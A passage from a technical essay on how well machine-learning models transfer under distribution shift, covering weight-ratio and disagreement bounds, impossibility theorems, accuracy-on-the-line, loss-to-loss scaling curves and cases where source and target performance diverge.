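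Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, report that such bounds are usually vacuous in practice and often intractable to compute. Their alternative considers only the classifier that training produced, rather than the whole class. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic must be a linear function of the first network's features (the numbers it computes internally) or of its output scores. If this training produces little disagreement on target inputs, they consider the first classifier fairly safe to use on the target.

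This works only if the true labels are no worse for the classifier than the worst simple critic. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. With critics that used the output scores, the true error stayed within the bound in 98.9% of cases. Four earlier methods were closer on average (7 to 11 points off, against 15), but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. As Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted, the assumption held less often, in 75% of cases, for networks trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart. So an error bound for a deep network can be informative under a shift, but it requires a substantive assumption about the world, and Rosenfeld and Garg say that no bound of this sort is possible without one.

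### Dividing by a weight ratio

The argument from scale needs a bound that shrinks in proportion to source error. The weight ratio supplies one. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) credits the idea to work that Ben-David and others published in 2012, and Aaronson and colleagues use a version with a threshold $\epsilon$, the target error we are willing to accept:

$$r(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\, \Pr_T[E] \ge \epsilon} \frac{\Pr_S[E]}{\Pr_T[E]}$$

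The weight ratio is the smallest value of a set's source probability divided by its target probability, over all sets of inputs $E$ with probability at least $\epsilon$ on the target. It cannot exceed 1, because the set of all inputs has probability 1 on both. A ratio of 0.05 means that every such set is at most 20 times rarer on the source than on the target.

Now assume that the two distributions share a labelling rule, and let $E$ be the set of inputs that $h$ gets wrong. Its probability is $\epsilon_S(h)$ on the source and $\epsilon_T(h)$ on the target. If the target error is at least $\epsilon$, this set is one of those in the definition, so $\epsilon_S(h) \ge r(\epsilon)\,\epsilon_T(h)$. Hence

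$$\epsilon_T(h) < \epsilon \quad \text{or} \quad \epsilon_T(h) \le \frac{\epsilon_S(h)}{r(\epsilon)}$$

The proof doesn't involve a hypothesis class, so it applies to a network of any size. We need VC dimension only if we want to infer the source error from a perfect fit to the training data. Aaronson and colleagues then get the sample size for a target error of $\epsilon$ by replacing $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon\, r(\epsilon)$ in the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, so a ratio of 0.05 requires a little more than 20 times as much data.

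If the ratio is 0.05 at $\epsilon = 0.001$, a model with a source error of 0.001 has a target error of at most 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02, or 2%. Reducing the source error tenfold, to 0.0001, lowers this limit to 0.2%. The argument from scale relies on this proportional decrease, which the additive bound does not provide. A further tenfold reduction would give 0.02%, but that is below $\epsilon$, so the guarantee is only that the target error is less than 0.1%. A tighter guarantee would require the ratio at a smaller $\epsilon$, which may be lower because more sets of inputs then count.

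If the ratio is 0, the only guarantee is the trivial one. Some set of inputs that matters on the target may then have no probability on the source, so a classifier can be wrong on all of it and still have zero source error. Aaronson and colleagues concede that this is usual in the cases people care about, since real targets contain inputs that the source never produces. If such inputs are rare, they can add only a little to the target error. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives them a separate term in its bound, so if they make up 10% of the target, they can add at most 10 percentage points to the error.

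Any uncertainty about the source error is also divided by the ratio, so the source error must be measured more precisely. With 10,000 held-out examples, the allowance for bad luck was 1.2 points, which becomes 24 points on the target if the ratio is 0.05. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1.5 million held-out examples.

Broadening the source can raise the ratio. If a share $w$ of the source consists of draws from the target distribution, every event has at least $w$ times its target probability on the source, so the ratio is at least $w$ for every $\epsilon$. Adding cat-shelter photographs to a collection that had none raises the ratio for the cat shelter from near zero to at least their share of the new collection. But the shares must sum to 1, so a source divided equally among 20 domains guarantees each a ratio of at least 0.05. With 1,000 domains the guarantee falls to 0.001,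 and a source error of 0.001 is then compatible with getting everything wrong in one of them.

Broader training data extends the guarantee to more targets but weakens it for each one, so scale has to lower source error fast enough to compensate. The argument still largely holds, because it claims success on many targets, not on all. The errors over the 1,000 domains must average 0.001, so at most 50 of the domains can have an error of 2% or more. A domain picked at random will therefore probably have a low error, but there is no such assurance for a particular rare domain.

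### The same argument for language models

A language model's loss can't reach zero, so "error" in the bound above doesn't quite fit it. Excess loss does. For a context $x$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that token $y$ comes next and $q(y \mid x)$ the model's. The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}}_{\text{excess loss } k(x)}$$

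*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) calls decompositions of this kind standard. The entropy is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The excess $k(x)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. It is at least zero in every context, because no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities.

Now let $s(x)$ and $t(x)$ be the probabilities of context $x$ on source and target, and suppose that no context is more than $B$ times as likely on the target as on the source. If the true next-token probabilities are the same in both distributions, then $k(x)$ is the same function in both, and

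$$\sum_x t(x)\,k(x) \le B \sum_x s(x)\,k(x)$$

The target's excess loss is at most $B$ times the source's. Here $1/B$ is the same weight ratio as before, applied to each context separately, and there is no $\epsilon$ because the condition holds for every context. The bound requires that $k(x)$ is never negative. Otherwise, gains in some contexts might offset large losses in others, and a target made up of the contexts with large losses could have an excess loss far greater than $B$ times the source average.

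With $B = 20$ and a source excess of 0.01 per token (in natural logarithms), the target excess is at most 0.2. At that limit, the model gives the actual next token, on geometric average, about 82% of the probability that a perfect predictor would. Its total loss may be higher or lower on the target than on the source, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, even for a perfect predictor.

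However, the excess loss of 0.01 can't be measured. Chen and colleagues point out that it depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown, so in practice people use the total loss as an upper limit on it. The total is a poor substitute here because multiplying a total loss of 2 by 20 gives 40, much worse than the loss of 11.5 a model would get by guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens.

The requirement of equal next-token probabilities is stricter than it looks. "The patient was given" has different likely continuations in a children's hospital's records than on the internet as a whole. A longer context that makes the hospital obvious reduces the difference. Exam questions raise a different problem, because users want the correct answer, which isn't always what people typically write after a question online.

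Even a small excess per token doesn't guarantee good answers, because the excess adds up over an answer. At 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token answer has an excess of 10. Chen and colleagues study best-of-N, in which the model produces N answers and a checker keeps the best one. They define the coverage profile as the probability that an answer drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. Best-of-N succeeds only if the coverage profile is small. They prove that it is at most the total excess divided by $\log(N/e)$. With an excess of 10 and a million answers, this bound still allows a coverage profile as high as 78%.

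In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage could get worse during training even as the excess loss kept falling, so a better next-token predictor was sometimes worse at best-of-N. A more hopeful theorem shows that next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves the loss, and without the dependence on length, but it only concerns coverage of the pretraining distribution. Extending the result to a particular task requires dividing by the probability that the data distribution gives a correct answer, much as the weight ratio does. If that probability is 10%, a coverage failure on the data becomes an error ten times as large on the task.

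### What no learning method can do

Both bounds depend on conditions besides low source error. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that a learning method cannot in general do without such conditions, however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs it is given. They consider three conditions: a small HΔH-divergence, a small $\lambda$, and covariate shift (a shared labelling rule). A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are together enough, as the additive bound shows, but they prove that covariate shift plus only one of the other two is not enough.

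Their main example, adapted here with more points and different labels, places 2,000 points on a line, numbered from 0. The source consists of the 1,000 odd points, all labelled "cat", and the target consists of the 1,000 even points, all labelled "dog". The hypothesis class contains the thresholds, which answer "dog" to the left of some position and "cat" to the right of it. Two thresholds disagree on a stretch of the line, and any stretch contains almost equally many odd and even points, so the divergence between source and target is tiny. The labelling rule is formally the same in both distributions, because "odd is cat, even is dog" describes all the points. Yet a threshold that answers "cat" everywhere is perfect on the source and wrong on the entire target. This failure is reflected in $\lambda$, which is almost 1, but a learner can't calculate $\lambda$ without target labels.

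We can turn this into a theorem about all learning methods by comparing two possible worlds. The even points are all cats in one world and all dogs in the other, and the odd points are cats in both. The learner receives the same data in both worlds. Whatever it outputs, its target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss, however much source data it has.

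Another of their examples bears directly on the argument from scale. The source is uniform over the interval from 0 to 1, and the target is uniform over the last hundredth of it. Every label is "dog" except in the two hundredths just before the target region, where the label is "cat". The best threshold on the source predicts "cat" from the start of that stretch onward. Its source error is 1% and its target error is 100%, because it mislabels the whole target region and nothing else. The weight ratio is 0.01, so the weight-ratio bound on target error is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. The bound is therefore exact here, and no one could improve it without further assumptions.

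Giving more weight to the source examples that resemble the target would cure this case. But in a companion example, the target's labels are "cat" instead. The original threshold is then perfect on the target, and the reweighted one is wrong on all of it. The data that the learner sees are the same in both examples, and neither the divergence nor $\lambda$ differs by much. (The companion example breaks the shared labelling rule.)

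The odd and even points in this example never coincide, but the result doesn't depend on that. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* notes that giving each missing point a tiny probability makes both distributions cover the same points and changes nothing important. The source has to put enough weight on the target's inputs, and being above zero isn't enough.

These theorems cover the worst case, which includes labellings nobody would use in practice, such as labelling photographs by whether their position on a line is odd or even. Rosenfeld and Garg observe that if the true labels were ever chosen to defeat a classifier, we would see test accuracies of exactly 0%. Transfer can therefore still succeed in practice without enough overlap, but the theorems imply that any such success must depend on the real labels and the learning method's inductive bias.

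### Do measured divergences predict transfer?

Several recent studies have tested whether measured gaps between distributions predict which transfers go well, as one might expect if the gap limits transfer. The results are mixed.

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on one language task and tested it on another without further training, for six pairs of tasks. He compared the risk on the second task with three measures of the difference between distributions: KL divergence, maximum mean discrepancy (which compares average features) and Wasserstein distance (the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other). In his regressions, each explained 7% to 11% of the variation in risk, while two measures he proposed, based on shared features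 and the complexity of the second task, together explained 83%.

Six pairs are very few for a regression with two predictors, and Gao's published numbers are inconsistent. Based on his values for each pair, Wasserstein distance has a correlation of 0.96 with target risk and explains about 92% of the variation, not the 9% he reports. The experiment therefore can't support his conclusion that classical divergences fail.

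There is better evidence for it elsewhere. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted versions of the images. Between two of the corrupted sets, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of features, moved only from 223.36 to 224.04, while accuracy dropped from 61% to 47%. MMD behaved similarly. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026), the models detect faults in electrical grids, and each learns from the signals at one relay before a test at another. Over 56 pairs of relays, the correlation between squared MMD and the rate of false alarms was −0.38, so larger gaps went with slightly fewer false alarms. (The result comes from a single training run, and the pairs share models and relays.)

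The relay study's result has a plausible explanation. A model that misclassifies most of the target's normal signals as faults may map them all to one small region of its feature space, which makes the measured gap smaller when the model makes many errors. More generally, two sets of inputs can have similar averages and still lie on different sides of a classifier's boundary.

But *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026), which made the largest set of comparisons, found a strong positive rank correlation between a KL divergence and error on the new dataset. It tested models that predict the paths of road users on all 552 ordered pairs of 24 datasets, and measured the divergence between learned summaries of the scenes. So some divergences do predict transfer in some fields.

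These negative results undermine the habit of treating a small measured distance as evidence that a model will transfer, but they don't test the theorems themselves. An upper bound can be true and still predict error poorly, because the actual error may be far below it. The studies also didn't measure the HΔH-divergence or the weight ratio, which are much harder to estimate. *ODD* (2025), a method for predicting target error, gives that difficulty as the reason theoretical bounds are seldom useful for such predictions.

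### What the argument needs besides low source error

The target distribution has to follow approximately the same labelling rule as the source, and source data cannot show that it does, however much there is. For language models, this assumption is probably reasonable when the context makes clear what kind of text it is, but doubtful when the desired answer differs from what people usually write.

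Source error also has to be low relative to the weight ratio. A source error of 0.1% is excellent if the target resembles 5% of the source, but guarantees nothing if it resembles only 0.1%. Using the argument to explain a particular success therefore requires an estimate of how much of the pretraining data resembled the test, which is an empirical question and often a difficult one. Source and target performance often improve together across models. The weight-ratio bound is one possible explanation, but the same pattern could also arise where the bound guarantees nothing.

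Low source error guarantees nothing about inputs that have zero probability under the source distribution. If large models do well on such inputs, inductive bias must be part of the explanation. The argument from scale is therefore testable in principle. To the extent that a large model's advantage comes from overlap between its training data and the target, that advantage should shrink on targets the training data left out.

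## How well does source performance predict performance elsewhere?

In comparisons of thousands of models, lower source error usually goes with lower target error, often so regularly that researchers can predict one from the other. But models with equal source error can still differ a lot on the target, especially when they learned from different data, and on some shifts models with lower source error even have higher target error. Low source error therefore doesn't fully explain why large pretrained models succeed on new distributions.

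### Language models and a constant penalty

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on a single source, WebText2, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They measured the loss on fresh WebText2 pages and on four other collections: two of books, the English Wikipedia, and Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web. As the models grew, the loss on the other collections fell in parallel with the loss on the source, so the gap between them seemed to stay roughly constant. If a small model's loss were 0.3 higher on Wikipedia than on WebText2 (an invented figure), a much larger model's loss would also be about 0.3 higher on Wikipedia, but both of its losses would be lower than the small model's.

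Performance on the other collections also did not depend on how a model had reached its source loss. A large model partway through training did about as well on them as a small, fully trained model with the same source loss.

This result suggests that target loss depends almost entirely on source loss, which is better than the weight-ratio bound would lead us to expect. That bound allows the target's excess loss to be many times the source's, whereas here a drop of 0.1 on the source came with a drop of about 0.1 on the target. The evidence is narrow, though, because the targets were largely English prose and the source presumably included plenty of similar writing. The penalty is also a difference in total loss, not excess loss, and it grew very slowly with model size.

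### Accuracy on the line

Image classifiers showed a similar pattern when several groups rebuilt well-known test sets by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy was lower on the rebuilt sets, but it could be predicted almost perfectly from accuracy on the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how far this pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. These ranged from nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, to large neural networks.

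When they plotted target accuracy against source accuracy, the points fell close to a line, most clearly after a change of scale. They replaced each accuracy with its probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In these units,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx \text{slope} \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + \text{offset}$$

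with a separate slope and offset for each pair of distributions. The table gives some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Source and target | What changes | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | Test set rebuilt by the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | Same classes, pictures from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
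| CIFAR-10 to foggy CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | Test set rebuilt by the same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 | Later years; accuracy in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to cameras at new sites, pretrained models | Angle, lighting, background | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | Angle, lighting, background | 63 | 0.536 |

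On CIFAR-10.2, changing a network's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. Even networks trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 stayed on the line.

Miller and colleagues found target accuracies that were clearly lower than source accuracies but still highly predictable from them. The additive bounds do not predict this, because they make target accuracy predictable only where it nearly equals source accuracy.

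One exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours. The target images come from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between source and target accuracy. A line also fit poorly for CIFAR-10 images with random noise added to each pixel ($R^2 = 0.44$), and for a version of the wildlife data split differently into training and test images.

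### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the phenomenon. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats, both equally common, and each input is $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$. Here $\mu$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that separates the classes, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers "dog" when $\theta \cdot x$ is positive. The probit of its source accuracy is then

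$$z_S = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The target distribution rescales $\mu$ by a factor $\alpha$ and the noise by a factor $\gamma$, and it also moves the class centres by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting these gives the target probit:

$$z_T = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, z_S + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

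In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The last fraction is therefore tiny, typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$, and every linear classifier lies close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a source accuracy of 97.7% corresponds to about 92% on the target, and 84% corresponds to about 76%.

The result depends on $\Delta$ being unrelated to $\theta$. If an adversary who knew the classifier chose $\Delta$ to do as much damage as possible, the line would disappear. In this model, the line appears because the shift hurts all classifiers in the same way, whatever they rely on. A low source error gives no special protection against a shift that targets the classifier.

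The model also explains why source accuracy is a weaker predictor under pixel noise. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so noise that is equally strong in all directions can affect two classifiers with the same source accuracy very differently. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Effective robustness

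Once most models lie on a line, the distance from it becomes a useful measure. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already defined effective robustness as a model's target accuracy minus the target accuracy that the line predicts for it:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_T(f) - g\big(\text{acc}_S(f)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the line for standard models, converted back to ordinary accuracies. They compare a model that scores 80% on the source and 75% on the target with one that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the target, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from source to target, compared with 5 for the first. If the line predicted target accuracies of 70% and 80% (these predictions are invented), the models' effective robustness would be $+5$ and $-4$ points.

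Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had been modified with the aim of making them robust. On shifts between naturally collected datasets, most of these modifications did not raise accuracy above what the models' source accuracy predicted. Some models trained on much more data did exceed the prediction, but only slightly. The difference, called effective robustness, was 2.1 percentage points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories and 1.5 for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. A large dataset did not guarantee a gain, since of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other $-0.23$.

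High effective robustness doesn't guarantee good performance, either. Networks trained to resist small, deliberate pixel changes scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames. But the same training generally lowered their accuracy on that test, by an average of 8.5 points for one common architecture.

The argument from scale explains why models move along the line as their source error falls. Gains in effective robustness need another explanation, and broader training data is the best candidate. But these plots measure source performance by accuracy on ImageNet, and the Instagram networks learned mainly from other data. A pretrained model may lie above the ImageNet line only because the data it mainly learned from is closer to the target than ImageNet is.

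Miller and colleagues ran into this complication when they added pretrained models to their plots. Networks that they pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, though higher up. The same procedure gave a different line for the wildlife cameras. Perhaps ImageNet photographs come from more varied viewpoints than the wildlife training set, which would help with new camera angles but not with satellite images, where the view is always from above. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without any fine-tuning also left the line, and their accuracy on the original and rebuilt test sets was more nearly equal. (CLIP, which learned from captioned images, also lay slightly above the line.)

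### From one loss to another

Later work returned to language models with many more pairs of distributions. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets that ranged from general web text to mathematics and pure computer code. They then tested each model on the other datasets and on multiple-choice questions. The losses followed a curve of the form

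$$L_T(f) \approx K\,\big(L_S(f) - E_S\big)^{\kappa} + E_{T|S}$$

$L_S(f)$ and $L_T(f)$ are the source and target losses of a model $f$ trained on the source. $E_S$ is the lowest source loss that such models would reach with unlimited size and data, and $E_{T|S}$ is the target loss of a model that reaches $E_S$. $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. If both equal 1, the target loss is the source loss plus $E_{T|S} - E_S$, which is the constant penalty of Kaplan and colleagues.

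The exponent $\kappa$ determines whether the same improvement in source loss lowers the target loss by more or by less as the model gets better. Suppose $K = 1$ and a model's source loss falls from 1 above its floor to 0.5 above it, and then to 0.25. With $\kappa = 2$, a larger value than they usually found, the target loss falls by 0.75 and then by 0.19. Per unit of source improvement, the second step lowers the target loss half as much as the first. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the second step lowers it about 40% more than the first.

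$\kappa$ was close to 1 for most pairs of datasets. It was clearly above 1 when models trained on text with little or no code were tested on pure code, so improvement on English helped less and less with code. For multiple-choice questions it was often below 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that text resembling such questions may be rare in the training data, so that only larger or longer-trained models fit it.

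Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the curves to predict the loss of models with 3.3 billion weights, trained with 20 times the computation of the largest run used to fit the curves. They based the predictions on small runs and one large run on a different dataset. The average error was below 2% for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, but between 10% and 18% for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

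The most important term for the argument from scale is $E_{T|S}$. $E_T$ is the lowest target loss that models trained on the target itself would reach. When the conditions of the weight-ratio bound hold, the target's excess loss goes to zero as the source's does, so $E_{T|S}$ should equal $E_T$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that $E_{T|S}$ could be substantially higher, even between two training mixtures that look much alike. In those cases, the target loss levels off above $E_T$, and more scale on the same source wouldn't lower it further. At least one of the bound's conditions must fail for these pairs, so either the source never produces some of the target's contexts or it continues them differently.

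This conclusion relies on extrapolation, because none of the models reached its floor. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the floors fundamentally difficult to estimate and suspect that poor estimates cause many of their fits to fail. Also, over the range of models they trained, a source that covers the target's contexts extremely thinly might look like one that misses them.

### What moves the curve

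The 528 models shared one architecture and one training recipe, so the experiment couldn't show whether either affected the curve. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied both in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) from both their own runs and public models. They isolated the effect of each factor by comparing models that matched in the others.

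| What they changed | Range | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of The Pile | Large |
| Tokeniser, which splits text into tokens | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama and GPT (transformers), Mamba (a state-space model) | Slight |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Negligible |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | Negligible |
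| Optimisation | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay | Negligible |

The small effect of architecture is surprising because Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier token.

Four of their models show the size of these effects. Each has about 420 million weights and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. All four have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu text that none of them trained on. C4 is cleaned web text, The Pile is a mixture of many kinds of source, and MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects.

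| Model and training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, The Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| Llama, The Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |

Replacing Mamba with Llama changes the HellaSwag loss by at most 0.03, while replacing The Pile with C4 lowers it by about 0.3. The same change of data raises the MMLU loss by 0.5 to 0.9, so neither dataset is better on both benchmarks. Architecture also matters somewhat on MMLU, where the two C4 models differ by 0.29. A single loss on a reference text can therefore hide large differences between models trained on different data.

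These results support the argument from scale in one respect. With the pretraining data fixed, using a larger model or training for longer lowers the source loss, and the target loss falls with it along a smooth curve, whatever the architecture. We would expect this if source loss determined target loss.

But the data determine which curve a model follows, so source loss alone doesn't explain how well it does on a particular target. This fits the weight-ratio bound, in which the overlap between source and target matters as much as source error, but not the looser idea that enough scale will produce success anywhere. Loss can also fall smoothly without the model succeeding at the task. A Mamba model followed the curve on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

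The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves are very small by current standards. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but did not test this at the scale of recent chatbots. Some public models departed from the curves, possibly because they use the same weights for reading tokens and for predicting them.

### When the better model on the source is the worse one on the target

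Miller and colleagues found distribution shifts where source and target accuracy are weakly related. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports shifts where higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy.

They went back to the Camelyon17 tumour images and took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their earlier training. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The differences in source accuracy were small, so they also trained layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These layers covered a much wider range of source accuracy. Target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point, and then it fell.

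Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the layers with ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the points formed a vertical line instead of the falling pattern, because source accuracies were similar while target accuracies varied widely. A large study that reported no trade-offs had found the same vertical line. Teney and colleagues also found negative relations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets.

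Their explanation is that a feature can be informative on the source and misleading on the target. A simplified version of their mathematical example shows how this can make target performance rise and then fall as source performance improves. Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ from two features. The first equals $y$ plus random error with variance 1 on both the source and the target. The second equals $y$ plus independent random error with variance $v$, which is 0.25 on the source and 4 on the target. If the model gives weight $w$ to the second feature and $1 - w$ to the first, its expected squared error is $(1-w)^2 + w^2 v$.

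| Weight on the second feature | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Giving the second feature a small weight, up to 0.2, reduces error on both distributions. As the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, source error keeps falling but target error rises. The model with a weight of 0.8 has the lowest possible source error, but by far the highest target error of the four. More source data would only make training more likely to find this model.

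This example doesn't contradict the weight-ratio bound, because the bound assumes that the two distributions share a labelling rule, and here the best prediction from the same pair of features differs between them. But a developer who chose the model with the lowest source error would unknowingly choose one that performs poorly on the other distribution.

Label errors can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and nuisance features, which carry no useful signal, can together make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. For linear classifiers, it also proves a lower bound on target error and gives conditions under which that error must be large.

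Most of these results concern classifiers for one narrow task, and it isn't clear how often large pretrained models behave the same way. A broad source may contain settings where a misleading feature fails, which would make a model less likely to rely on it. But pretraining doesn't rule the problem out. Teney and colleagues cite work on copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and scored alike on the source, but their scores varied widely on a test set called HANS.

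### Equal loss, unequal results

A more direct test is to hold the pretraining loss fixed and see whether anything else affects performance on other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this with simplified languages generated from random grammars, chains of hidden states, and an existing language model with a reduced vocabulary. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, such as 3.196 for one of the grammars. They then trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum. To measure how useful a model was for other tasks, they either trained a simple classifier on its internal features or fine-tuned the whole network.

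Models with almost the same loss turned out to differ in three situations:

- Further training kept improving the results on the new tasks after the loss had stopped falling.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models trained with an added objective, designed to spoil the later tasks without raising the loss, did worse than ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues also considered an imaginary model whose features are simply the correct probabilities for the missing word. This model has the lowest possible loss, yet a classifier did better with the features of ordinary trained models, so good prediction only partly explains why those features were useful. They attribute the rest to the training algorithm, which they prove favours flat minima, settings of the weights around which the loss rises slowly. Among models with equal loss, those at flatter minima did better on the new tasks.

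These experiments involved little or no distribution shift. For two of the three kinds of language, the test sentences had the same distribution as the training sentences. Two models that give identical probabilities in every context are interchangeable for anyone who uses those probabilities directly. They can differ only in how well their features serve another purpose or how they respond to further training. This may be why the results seem to conflict with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that size made no difference at a given loss. Their study measured predictions without further training, on models whose loss was still well above the minimum.

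Liu and colleagues use the term "saturation regime" for the situation where a model's probabilities equal the true ones. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to study language models, argues that theorists should focus on this regime. Language models already have low training and test loss, so they generalise in the statistical sense. Theorists still have to explain the behaviour that this doesn't determine, and the paper gives rule extrapolation as an example.

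Suppose a model is trained on a language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the a's come first, and the numbers of a's and b's match. A prompt that begins with "b" breaks the first rule, so it never occurs in the training data. The model might still complete it so that the numbers match, or it might produce nonsense. Its source loss can be the lowest possible in both cases, so only its inductive bias can determine which it does, as with the yellow corner pixel.

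Real models probably haven't reached saturation. Liu and colleagues say that reaching it on large natural datasets was too expensive at the time. In unsaturated models, differences in source loss still matter, and the regularities that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found apply.

Some other measurement on source data might predict failure elsewhere when source performance doesn't. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for one in the features of image networks in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (ICLR 2026). The features of all pictures in a class form a cloud of points, and they measured its effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads that matter for telling classes apart. After training networks on CIFAR-10, they froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them to recognise the new classes in CIFAR-100.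 Across five architectures, the correlation with accuracy on the new classes was between 0.68 and 0.95 for effective dimension, and between 0.12 and 0.76 for source accuracy.

Networks with very compact clouds did worst. One sentence of the presentation has the direction reversed, but the plots and the discussion both show this result. A plausible reason is that a network can discard information its original labels don't require. If it maps all cats to nearly the same point, its features are useless for telling breeds apart, even though they are excellent for recognising cats.

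They then compared older and newer weights for 20 public ImageNet architectures on nine other datasets. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but choosing by that accuracy picked the better weights for the new dataset only 37.22% of the time, which is worse than chance. Choosing by geometry was right 73.02% of the time. No whole number out of the 180 comparisons gives 73.02%, so the two percentages probably don't cover the same cases. As in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the test required new classes and a newly trained classifier. It is therefore stronger evidence about how reusable features are than about whether a model's existing answers remain correct after a shift.

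### What a correlation across models can show

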